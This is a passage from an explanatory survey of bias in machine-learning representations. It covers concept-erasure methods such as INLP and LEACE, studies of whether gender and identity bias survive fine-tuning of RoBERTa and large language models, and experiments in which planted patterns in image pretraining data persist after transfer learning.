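INLP halved the gap for the two pretrained representations, although the input still contained every name and pronoun. It also lowered accuracy by five to six points. With BERT, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470.

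Gender can be undetectable in a set of vectors across all biographies but still detectable among nurses alone, and the true positive rate is calculated separately for each occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained the gender classifier in each round only on people from one randomly chosen occupation, which probably helped.

How much accuracy is lost depends on how closely the protected attribute is tied to the task. In a separate experiment on the sentiment of tweets, the researchers varied the share of happy tweets that were in African American English. At 50%, INLP reduced the gap between dialects from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76% to 75%. At 80%, it reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

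### LEACE and the theorem behind it

Linear classifiers can be blocked without hundreds of rounds. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only the direction that joins the average vectors of the two groups. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the rest of the space less.

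Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one step is enough. For an embedding Z and a protected attribute A, the following conditions are equivalent:

- Z linearly guards A, meaning that no linear predictor of A from Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The average embedding is the same in every group.
- Every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with A.

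The last two conditions are easy to connect. If there are two groups and a share q of people have A = 1, then for each coordinate i

Cov(Zᵢ, A) = q(1 − q)(E[Zᵢ | A = 1] − E[Zᵢ | A = 0]),

which is zero exactly when the group averages are equal.

If the groups have the same average embedding, a linear predictor of group membership can do no better than a constant prediction under a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. The predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average embedding, so its average output is the same for every group. Replacing every output with that shared average gives a constant prediction, and because the loss is convex, this never increases the expected loss.

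LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves zero covariance while moving the vectors as little as possible. Its formula is

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding. The matrix W "whitens" the data, rescaling it so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that is correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from z. For two groups, write c for the covariance of Z with A and Σ for the covariance matrix of Z. If Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

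r(z) = z − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

The fraction is a single number that sets how far z moves along c. Taking the covariance of each side with A gives c − c = 0, as required.

In the two-dimensional example, the female-leaning words average (0.5, 0.6) and the male-leaning words average (−0.5, −0.4). These averages differ by (1, 1), so LEACE removes that direction. The only information left is the second coordinate minus the first, which is 0.1 for nurse and receptionist, −0.1 for engineer and 0.3 for captain, so both groups now average 0.1.

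But equal averages do not imply equal acceptance rates. A cut-off of 0.2 on the remaining number would accept only "captain", or half of the male-leaning words and none of the female-leaning ones. Linear guarding is therefore weaker than the independence that guarantees demographic parity.

### Why the gap can return when the head is retrained

Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on occupation prediction, using frozen BERT vectors. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classification head on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

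A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages over everyone, not within each occupation. Take the invented shortlist from earlier, where 10% of the women and 30% of the men are surgeons. Suppose that a linear score is on average d points higher for surgeons than for non-surgeons, in both groups. If non-surgeons average m_w among women and m_m among men, the overall averages are m_w + 0.1d and m_m + 0.3d. LEACE makes these equal, so

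m_w − m_m = 0.2d.

Women then necessarily score higher than men in the same occupation, by a fifth of the difference in score between surgeons and non-surgeons. This shift may narrow an existing gap or create one in the opposite direction. It also leaves gender detectable within each occupation, so a refitted head can use it.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that, when the task label and the attribute are associated, a linear score that is informative about the task cannot have equal group averages both overall and within each task label. This is the linear counterpart of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. SPLINCE, a refinement of LEACE described in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), preserves the covariance between the embedding and the task label, but He and colleagues show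 that it cannot avoid the conflict.

Their alternative is to erase the attribute separately within each task label. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). LEACE reduced a linear head's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731, while erasure within labels left it at 0.865. Given the diagnosis, an attacker could infer whether a tube was present about equally well after either method, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.767.

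Erasing within labels had a clear advantage only when the attribute and the task were strongly associated. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method also requires reliable task labels. If the labels are biased, as in the health and hate-speech cases, it equalises averages within the wrong groups.

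### What a non-linear head can recover

Linear guarding does not restrict a nonlinear head. In the two-dimensional example after LEACE, the rule "between 0 and 0.2" picks out exactly the female-leaning words, although a fitted logistic regression would detect no gender information. The same difference appears in the photographs of faces, where He and colleagues found that after LEACE, linear attackers reached average AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

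Even a linear head can reveal non-linear information if it chooses among several classes. Suppose a head sorts the four remaining numbers into low, middle and high. Only "nurse" and "receptionist" fall in the middle class, so the predicted class reveals the erased attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that predictions from a multi-class head can leak all of the erased information. This leak matters when another component takes the predictions as input, for example when a recruiter's ranking system uses predicted occupations.

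Belrose and colleagues conjectured that it would be intractable to prevent every non-linear model from recovering an attribute, while keeping the useful content, without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. Later work partly fits that view. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a function that erases an attribute perfectly, but using it requires knowing the distribution of the embeddings, which is hard to estimate from limited data.

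Practical methods have improved a great deal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports almost complete removal of gender from GloVe vectors, measured with non-linear classifiers. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti tested several earlier methods on the Bias in Bios dataset by trying to recover gender with non-linear classifiers. Even the best method left gender predictable 8 percentage points above chance from frozen BERT vectors, and 14 points above chance after fine-tuning BERT for the task.

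Obliviator trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the vectors and the attribute being removed, here gender, are independent. It brought the tested classifiers close to chance at predicting gender, but it also lowered accuracy at predicting occupation. The loss was smaller for vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than for BERT's, so how much accuracy is lost by removing gender depends partly on how a model mixes it with other information.

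Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the loss further. They trained an encoder to compress each vector and a decoder to reconstruct the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can leave it out without making reconstruction worse, and a penalty on statistical dependence encourages this. After erasure on BERT vectors, the tested classifiers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, which is close to chance. Occupation accuracy was about 74%, compared with 56% for Obliviator at the same level of erasure, or 61% when Obliviator could also use occupation labels.

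This largely overturns the older impression that non-linear erasure must either fail or ruin the task, but it is not a guarantee for real data. Simai and colleagues prove that their method is optimal if reconstruction is perfect, the compressed vectors are fully independent of gender, and everything else in the original vectors is also independent of gender. The last condition fails for the biographies, where occupation is not independent of gender. In a simulation, small violations did little damage. The researchers warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

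### Corrections that satisfy one test and fail another

A correction can also appear successful because of the test chosen. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) examined three corrections to the language models BERT and ALBERT. CDA continues pretraining on text with gendered words swapped. Context-debias retrains the model to make the vectors of stereotyped words perpendicular to those of gendered words. Sent-debias extends Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection to whole sentences.

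Two intrinsic measures, SEAT and LPBS, gave opposite results for the two debiasing methods on BERT. SEAT adapts WEAT to language models. LPBS measures how much a word such as "doctor" changes the probability that the model will fill a blank with "he" or "she". Context-debias greatly improved the SEAT score and worsened the LPBS score, while Sent-debias did the opposite. Part of the difference comes from a mismatch between Sent-debias and the standard LPBS test. Sent-debias edits the model's output but not its internal layers, so in that test it mostly changes the predictions for the pronouns, not the vectors of the stereotyped words.

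Tokpo and colleagues therefore tested for gender information directly by training a classifier to separate the vectors of words such as "she" and "woman" from those of "he" and "man". They then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". The classifier was least confident after Sent-debias, but it still assigned words to their stereotypical gender more accurately than after the other two corrections. On ALBERT, it was almost as accurate as with no correction. Shrinking the gender difference between vectors lowers measures of its size, but a head can compensate by giving the difference more weight.

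The researchers also trained the corrected models to classify occupations and toxic comments. None of the three corrections alone significantly reduced the gender gap in true positive rates, although Sent-debias did make predictions less sensitive to swapping gendered words. Changing the task data, either by deleting gendered words and names or by adding gender-swapped copies, reduced the gap more, and combining swapped task data with CDA reduced it most. Training on the task also changed the language models, so these results isolate the effect of the corrections less cleanly than the frozen-feature experiments do.

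### When the guarantee holds

If a cleaned representation is fully independent of gender, any head that receives nothing else is guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity. If the representation is only linearly guarded, a linear head is guaranteed to give men and women the same average score, but non-linear heads are not restricted. Neither condition ensures equal true positive rates, which is why the gaps for occupations shrank in these experiments but did not vanish.

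Even the weaker guarantee strictly applies only to the data used to compute the correction. The linear attackers in the study by He and colleagues did slightly better than chance because they were applied to new photographs. The error on new data tends to grow with the number of dimensions and shrink as the number of examples increases, so it is worst for small groups.

Later training can completely undo the removal of gender. LEACE and INLP compute their projections for one fixed set of vectors. If an engineer then fine-tunes the pretrained model, its vectors change and the old projection may no longer match the directions that carry gender. Keeping the projection in place during training doesn't guarantee that gender stays removed, because training can move gender information into directions that the projection preserves. Belrose and colleagues raise the similar possibility that a network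 trained under such a constraint could encode the attribute non-linearly.

Additional inputs can also undo the correction, sometimes even when they contain no information about gender themselves. The following example adapts an abstract one from He and colleagues. Suppose that the north and the south supply equally many applicants, and that half of the applicants from each region are women. One coordinate of the cleaned embedding is 1 for northern women and southern men, and 0 for everyone else. It equals 1 for half of the women and half of the men, so it contains no information about gender on its own, and neither does an applicant's region. But a non-linear head that receives both can determine every applicant's gender.

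## Fine-tuned text classifiers: occupation and toxicity

Most of the experiments on removing gender froze the pretrained model and trained only a head. Engineers often use full fine-tuning instead, in which training on the task data can change every weight, so a bias learned in pretraining, or a correction to it, may not survive in the finished classifier. The bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes in the pretrained model survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the task.

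### Changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter relative of BERT. They altered either the pretrained model or the task data, attached a new head, fine-tuned the whole network and measured the bias of the fine-tuned model. They trained about 60 variants in all.

One task was to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies, with the pronouns removed. The researchers measured downstream bias in each of the 28 occupations as a ratio of true positive rates:

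TPR ratio = TPR for she/her biographies / TPR for he/him biographies.

They measured upstream bias before fine-tuning, using sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse". An occupation's score is

log [P(she | occupation) / P(she)] − log [P(he | occupation) / P(he)],

where P(she) and P(he) are the model's probabilities when the occupation is hidden. If the word "nurse" doubles the probability of "she" and halves that of "he", the score is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39.

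The other task was to detect which of just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic. Downstream bias was the false positive rate for comments mentioning one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay", relative to the overall false positive rate. For upstream bias, RoBERTa completed sentences about each group, and a separate classifier rated how negative its 20 most likely words were.

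The researchers made five kinds of change:

- **No pretraining.** They started from random weights, so the model learned only from the task data.
- **Noise.** They added random numbers to the table of word vectors at the model's input.
- **Sent-debias.** For the occupation task, they subtracted γ times the gender component of each word vector, using the projection described earlier. Setting γ to 1 removes the component, and negative values strengthen it. They tried values from −50 to 50. At 50, the component points the opposite way and is 49 times its original size.
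- **Rebalancing.** They removed biographies with the commoner pronoun in each occupation, in steps, until the two pronouns were equally common.
- **Scrubbing.** They removed some or all of the comments that mentioned identity terms, or only the toxic ones.

For the occupation task, they compared each variant's bias with that of the unmodified model across the 28 occupations.

| Change | Correlation with original upstream bias | Correlation with original downstream bias |
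|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Sent-debias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Rebalanced task data | – | 0.94 |

Before fine-tuning, the pronoun associations of the model without pretraining were unrelated to RoBERTa's, yet after fine-tuning it was biased in much the same occupations. The task data can therefore produce this pattern without pretraining. They may not be its only source in the pretrained model, however, because pretraining might also be able to produce a similar pattern.

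The gaps also stayed roughly the same size. A high correlation alone does not show this, because halving every gap on the log scale would still give a correlation of 1. At every strength of Sent-debias, surgeons with he/him biographies were about 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those with she/her biographies. The original Bias in Bios study found the same ratio with a system that had no pretrained part.

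Uniform noise barely changed the upstream pattern but changed the downstream pattern more than anything else did. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the hypothesis were true.

### What the regression adds

Before any intervention, upstream and downstream bias were moderately correlated across occupations, at 0.43. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause, since web pages and online biographies both reflect who does which job. They fitted the regression

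log(TPR ratio) = β₁ · (pronoun score) + β₂ · (share of she/her biographies) + adjustments for model and sentence template.

Across all the pretrained variants, β₂ was 0.633, so a rise of 10 percentage points in an occupation's she/her share was associated with a 6.5% higher TPR ratio (e^0.0633 ≈ 1.065). The estimate of β₁ was −0.018, so lowering the pronoun score by 0.3, about as much as Sent-debias did for nurses, was associated with a ratio only 0.5% higher, whereas the hypothesis predicts a lower ratio.

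The results for the unmodified model show how the common cause works. With the pronoun score alone, the regression explained 3% of the variation in downstream bias, and the coefficient was positive. Adding the share of she/her biographies raised this to 50% and made the coefficient on the pronoun score negative. When the researchers measured the pronoun scores again after fine-tuning, the new scores followed the task data, and the original scores had no detectable influence.

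The regression is weaker evidence than the interventions because it compares occupations that differ in many ways besides their share of women, including how people write about them. It also has less data than the 140 observations for the unmodified model suggest, since these are 28 occupations, each repeated for five sentence templates. The regression supports the claim that the share of women predicts downstream bias, but it cannot establish that changing the share would change the bias.

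### The exception in toxicity detection

Pretraining mattered more for toxic comments. Starting from random weights or adding noise moved the median bias modestly towards zero, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. Some of the improvement may reflect a worse classifier, since accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4% without pretraining, though it was still 93.1% with uniform noise.

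Pretraining also has a larger role in the regression here. An increase of 0.1 in the negativity of RoBERTa's completions, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher rate. Steed and colleagues emphasise that the task data had the larger effect. But in the unmodified model, controlling for toxic mentions barely changed the coefficient on negativity (from 0.569 to 0.568), so this result is not explained by the common cause behind the occupation result.

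Scrubbing provides direct evidence that bias transfers from pretraining. When the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, a model without pretraining lost almost all of its original pattern of bias (correlation 0.09), while pretrained RoBERTa kept it (0.93). RoBERTa classified a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic, which it could not have learned from the scrubbed comments because none contained the word. In a small experiment in *Bias in Bios*, a network put heavy weight on "she" without seeing the word in training, which also suggests transfer.

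### Why rebalancing changed so little

The share of she/her biographies was the best predictor of bias in occupation classification. But equalising that share by resampling, which changes the number of biographies of each kind but not their text, left the bias almost unchanged in the pretrained model (correlation 0.94). Steed and colleagues suggest that the share is only a proxy for what the model learns from.

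Suppose 80% of male surgeons' biographies mention an operating theatre and 60% of female surgeons' do. A classifier that relies on this phrase identifies male surgeons correctly 1.33 times as often as female surgeons. Discarding male surgeons' biographies until there are as many men as women changes neither percentage, so the ratio stays at 1.33 unless retraining makes the classifier rely on different words.

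Pretraining may be another reason. In the toxicity task, either pretraining or the task data could produce the bias by itself. RoBERTa was biased even when the task data contained no mentions of the terms, and a model with random weights needed only a few mentions to show the same biases. Correcting only one source therefore has little visible effect.

Rewriting the task data seems to work better than resampling it. In experiments by Tokpo and colleagues, deleting gendered words from the training text or adding gender-swapped copies reduced the gap. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning a large language model on corrected tabular data made its predictions fairer than ordinary fine-tuning did.

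Rebalancing has given mixed results outside text as well. *SWiFT* (2025), a study of medical images, found that full fine-tuning on balanced data made fairness better than in the original model on some datasets and worse on others. Adding a fairness term to the training objective gave more consistent results.

### When an earlier correction carries over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about correcting bias upstream. They also used RoBERTa, but added a round of training. They first fine-tuned the model on one labelled task while correcting for bias, then replaced the head and fine-tuned the whole network on another dataset with no further correction.

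For hate speech, their correction penalised the model for relying on words that name groups. The importance of a word w in a text x, written φ(w, x), is the change in the model's prediction when w is removed. Training minimised

classification loss + α · Σ φ(w, x)²,

where the sum covers the group names in the text and α sets the strength of the penalty. For other tasks they trained the model to keep a second network, called an adversary, from predicting the protected attribute.

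They trained on posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, and tested on 77,000 sentences built from templates. They scored bias by adding up the absolute differences between the false positive rate for each of 25 group names and the overall rate, so lower scores are better.

| Training | Gab, then other Gab posts | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
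| Final dataset only, no correction | 21.50 | 20.01 | 11.51 |
| Both rounds, no correction | 17.67 | 14.00 | 8.26 |
| Both rounds, correction in the first | 10.02 | 12.23 | 6.86 |
| Final dataset only, with correction | 4.82 | 4.2 | 3.80 |

The second row is a control, because an extra round of training reduced bias even without a correction. When both rounds used Gab posts, the correction accounted for most of the improvement. When the datasets differed, the correction accounted for less than a third, and the difference between the second and third rows was within the variation between training runs. Correcting bias during the final round worked much better in all three cases.

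Correcting bias during the final round of training did not always work better than correcting it in the earlier round. Jin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier on tweets in African American English, all of which they assumed were harmless. Without any correction, the classifier was right 78.8% of the time. Correction during the final round lowered this to 77.5% or less, while an adversarial correction in the earlier round raised it to 81.2%.

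For gender, the earlier round of training increased the bias, even with a correction. The researchers trained RoBERTa to predict occupations while correcting for bias, then trained it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.27 points. It was 10.54 when the earlier round had no correction, and 8.04 when there was no earlier round. Attempts to correct several biases at once were unstable.

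The two studies intervened differently. Sent-debias edits word vectors, and nothing in the later training rewards the model for keeping the edit. Jin and colleagues trained the entire network to make similar decisions without relying on group names. When the final round of training began, the importance of those names was low, and so was its gradient, which measures how strongly it responds to small changes in the weights. Training was therefore less likely to restore the names' influence. Steed and colleagues see Jin and colleagues' results as compatible with their own because both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

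Freezing the corrected model to preserve the correction reduced bias in only one of three tests, and it lowered task performance in all three. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less freedom to fit the new task and so relies on simple spurious correlations.

### The dispute over measurement

Whether bias transfers depends partly on how researchers measure it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the task. They kept the word vectors frozen, so fine-tuning cannot have broken the link. Their results for English hate-speech detection showed no overall trend because they combined two opposite ones. Higher WEAT scores went with larger gaps in recall (the true positive rate) when the researchers adjusted finished vectors, but with smaller gaps when they adjusted the text used to train the vectors.

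The choice of embedding algorithm could reverse a bias. With unmodified fastText vectors, precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hate speech) was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women. With word2vec vectors, it was 4 points lower for hate speech against men.

Mismatched word lists explain part of the missing correlation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* reports correlations of −0.22 to 0.11 between WEAT and bias in pronoun resolution with the standard lists, and 0.83 to 0.91 with matched lists. For gender bias in hate-speech detection, the correlations were only −0.14 to 0.33 even with matched lists. A plausible reason for the difference is that pronoun resolution depends on how closely "she" is linked to "secretary", which is nearly what WEAT measures, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful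 word without being hate speech.

Steed and colleagues used the same 28 occupations upstream and downstream, so mismatched lists are less of a concern in their study. They found a correlation of 0.43 across occupations, meaning that the occupations RoBERTa stereotyped most tended to have the largest downstream gaps. This does not imply a correlation across models, which is what WEAT studies look for when they compare many models to see whether the less biased embedding gives the fairer system.

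The composition of the test data also affects some bias measurements. *Choose Your Lenses* fine-tuned RoBERTa on Bias in Bios and tested it on the original test data and on versions with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The correlation between an occupation's gap in true positive rate and its share of women was 0.78 on the original data and 0.75 on the balanced versions. The correlation for the gap in precision went from 0.71 to −0.89 when the researchers balanced the data by removing examples.

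Precision behaves this way because it depends on base rates. In the invented shortlist from earlier, men and women have identical true positive and false positive rates, but only 80 of the 170 women listed are surgeons (47%), compared with 240 of the 310 men (77%). If the test data contained 100 surgeons and 900 others of each gender, precision would be 47% for both, reflecting the equal error rates. The gap in the original data looks like bias against women, but it comes entirely from the smaller number of women who are surgeons.

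Yadav (2026) encountered a similar difficulty in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, an audit of models for matching people to jobs. Yadav measured how similar the embeddings of men's and women's biographies were within each occupation. Training a model to imitate a teacher model's outputs lowered the average similarity from 0.776 to 0.599, which looked like a large increase in bias. Training it to classify pairs of documents had no statistically significant effect. But after Yadav subtracted the average embedding from every vector, the difference for the imitation method became unstable and in some cases changed sign. Low similarity between men's and women's biographies may only mean that a model spreads all biographies further apart, including those of two men.

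### Fine-tuning larger and newer models

Arzaghi and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of whether a correction to a large language model survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three corrected models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on the income, employment and credit tasks. Fairness was better in 23 of 27 comparisons, usually by a small amount. In Llama 3.1, for example, the gap in probability between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers fell by about 90%, from 0.560 to 0.059, but the violation of equalized odds on the income task fell only from 0.300 to 0.280.

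Most of the exceptions came from the credit data, the smallest of the three datasets. On that data, correcting Llama increased the gap in acceptance rates from 0.050 to 0.118. Adding gender-swapped examples to the task data as well gave more consistent improvements across the three tasks.

Fine-tuning may also have been less able to undo the correction in these models than in RoBERTa. The researchers used LoRA, which keeps the existing weights fixed, including the corrected ones, and learns a small set of additional weights. These additional weights could still counteract the correction.

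The order of correction and fine-tuning matters for some models. *GRADIEND* (2025) applied its gender correction before or after fine-tuning on a pronoun-resolution test. GPT-2 lost the benefit when it was fine-tuned after the correction. For most of the other models, fine-tuning alone lowered the stereotype scores, and the correction added little.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) argues instead that ordinary fine-tuning cannot remove bias learned in pretraining. Its evidence is that changes computed to correct the base versions of Llama and Mistral also worked on versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The study scored stereotypes in the models' language, so it does not show whether the same bias would affect a classifier's decisions. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) concludes that earlier work had not shown significant transfer of bias through fine-tuning,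 but finds that bias can transfer when a model is adapted by prompting.

Newer studies also point to the task data as a source of bias. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) found lower true positive rates for women than for men in most of the models it tested, especially the fine-tuned one, and suggests that imbalance in the data may be the cause. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) attribute the amplification of bias during fine-tuning partly to training that minimises average error. They instead used distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case over a range of possible data distributions, and report much less bias with little loss of performance.

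To separate the effect of correcting the data from that of fine-tuning itself, *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) recommends comparing three models: the pretrained model, one fine-tuned on the original data and one fine-tuned on the corrected data. Without the model fine-tuned on the original data, a researcher could credit the correction with an improvement that any fine-tuning would have produced, as happened with most of the models in the pronoun test.

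## Image classifiers built on pretrained networks

Researchers can test bias transfer more directly with images than with text, by adding a mark to the pretraining pictures and checking whether the finished classifier still responds to it. Salman, Jain and colleagues did this in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) and concluded that pretrained biases tend to survive even when the task data do not contain them. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), Wang and Russakovsky concluded that fairly small changes to the task data can remove much of the bias. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies trained different parts of the network and used different kinds of task data.

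### A yellow square on the dogs

Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, so that a network trained on the modified dataset would associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the network to other tasks, such as classifying birds, flowers or cars, using training pictures without squares. As a control, they did the same with a network pretrained on the original ImageNet.

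To measure transfer, they added the square to test pictures and calculated how often it turned a correct prediction into a wrong one:

P(wrong with the square | right without it).

With frozen features, the square caused more errors in the network whose pretraining data included it than in the control, across a range of tasks. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Most of these experiments used ResNet-18, a small image network. The bias also transferred with frozen features in tests of other designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. But under full fine-tuning, the square affected every other design less than it affected ResNet-18, so the main experiments may overstate how much of the bias usually survives.

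Adding the square to more of the dog pictures made the pretrained network more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted one. A small fraction of marked pictures was enough for the bias to transfer.

The researchers then balanced the task data by adding the square to randomly chosen training pictures from every class, so that the square no longer indicated any label. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning, but some of it remained when the features were frozen.

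### Why training can leave a bias untouched

Salman and colleagues explain the survival of the bias with a linear classifier, whose score for an input x is w · x. The weights w start at their pretrained values. For a task example with label y (1 or 0), the gradient of the logistic loss is

(σ(w · x) − y) x,

where σ converts the score into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, so each update moves w along x. The total change in w therefore lies in the span of the task examples, which is the set of all vectors that scaling and adding the examples can produce. If a direction v is at right angles to every example, w · v never changes. With n examples and d input features, at least d − n independent directions have this property whenever n is smaller than d.

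For example, suppose a classifier separates dogs (y = 1) from cats (y = 0) using two features. The first is 1 for a dog-like face and −1 for a cat-like one. The second is 1 if the picture contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise. Pretraining has produced the weights w = (1, 4), and the task data consist of one dog and one cat, both without squares.

| Example | Label | Score | Probability of "dog" | Gradient |
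|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | (−0.27, 0) |
| Cat, (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | (−0.27, 0) |

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the first weight rises and the second stays at 4. Once the first weight reaches 3, the classifier gives an ordinary cat a 5% probability of being a dog. For a cat with a square, the score is −3 + 4 = 1, so the probability of being a dog is 73%. Testing on pictures without squares would not reveal the problem.

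Now add a dog with a square, (1, 1), and a cat with a square, (−1, 1). The gradient for the second weight becomes

[σ(w₁ + w₂) − 1] + σ(w₂ − w₁).

At the pretrained weights this is −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94, so the first update lowers w₂ sharply. The expression equals zero only when w₂ = 0, so balanced data push w₂ toward 0, where the square has no effect on the output. But the correction slows as the classifier improves. At w = (6, 2), the gradient is only 0.02, because the classifier already gives the cat with a square a 98% probability of being a cat. If the task is easy, training may end before the old dependence on the square has disappeared.

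Frozen features cause a different problem. The new head has no pretrained weights to preserve, but it can use only what the frozen layers provide. If those layers combine the two features into one number, z = x₁ + 4x₂, then an ordinary cat has z = −1, an ordinary dog has 1, a cat with a square has 3, and a dog with a square has 5. No single cut-off separates dogs from cats, however balanced the data. Real networks provide hundreds of numbers, which usually let a head avoid part of the bias, and last-layer correction relies on this.

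The linear argument does not apply exactly to full fine-tuning of a deep network. The same internal filters may respond to squares and to ordinary shapes, so training on unmarked pictures can also change the response to squares. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would lower w₂ even without marked examples. Both effects could help explain why less of the bias survived full fine-tuning.

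### Biases from ordinary photographs

Salman and colleagues also tested correlations between things that appear in ordinary photographs. They pretrained a network to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures in which people appeared with the dogs but not the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 cat pictures and 485 dog pictures, all without people. The classifier was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether they froze the pretrained features or fine-tuned the whole network.

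Another experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers pretrained one network to classify faces as young or old using 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They pretrained a control network on 2,500 of each. They then fine-tuned both networks for the same task on 10,000 new faces, of which 100%, 80% or 50% were women. Each gender included as many young people as old ones. In every case, the network pretrained on the skewed set remained more sensitive to gender than the control, whether the researchers froze its features or trained every layer.

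Finally, the researchers looked for biases that ordinary ImageNet training produces without any tampering. A chain-like pattern makes an ImageNet classifier more likely to predict "chainlink fence", and a yellow circle makes it more likely to predict "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 has neither class, but when the researchers laid these patterns over its test pictures, networks pretrained on ImageNet shifted their predictions heavily towards particular CIFAR-10 classes. This happened even after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 showed no such shift. Fine-tuning on a large dataset may therefore not correct a network's response to a pattern that the dataset does not contain.

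Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) report a possible medical example in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. They studied an attention head, a component that determines which parts of the picture the network draws on (not the classifier head discussed elsewhere). In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, the attention head focused on the top-left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, instead of on the lungs. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of the 123. The researchers' explanation is that the text correlates with how common a disease is at each hospital, so training does not discourage the network from reading it.

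This does not show that the text affects diagnoses. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the component in a classifier already fine-tuned on X-rays, the prediction changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. They infer that other components carry the same information. It is also possible that the classifier made little use of the text.

### How task data can overwrite a gender bias

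Wang and Russakovsky created a strongly biased starting point by training a network to classify CelebA faces as men or women. They also trained three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 pictures to detect one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men.

For seven attributes, the gender-trained network ended up no more biased than the controls. It was more biased than every control for the other four: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes ("eyebags"). Three factors help explain the difference.

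The first is how strongly the attribute correlates with gender in the task data. Wang and Russakovsky define this correlation level as

women with the attribute / (women with the attribute + men with the attribute).

If the data contain equal numbers of men and women, and 50% of the people with an attribute are women, gender doesn't help a classifier detect that attribute. The further that share is from 50%, the more useful gender becomes as a shortcut, and the less training favors discarding it.

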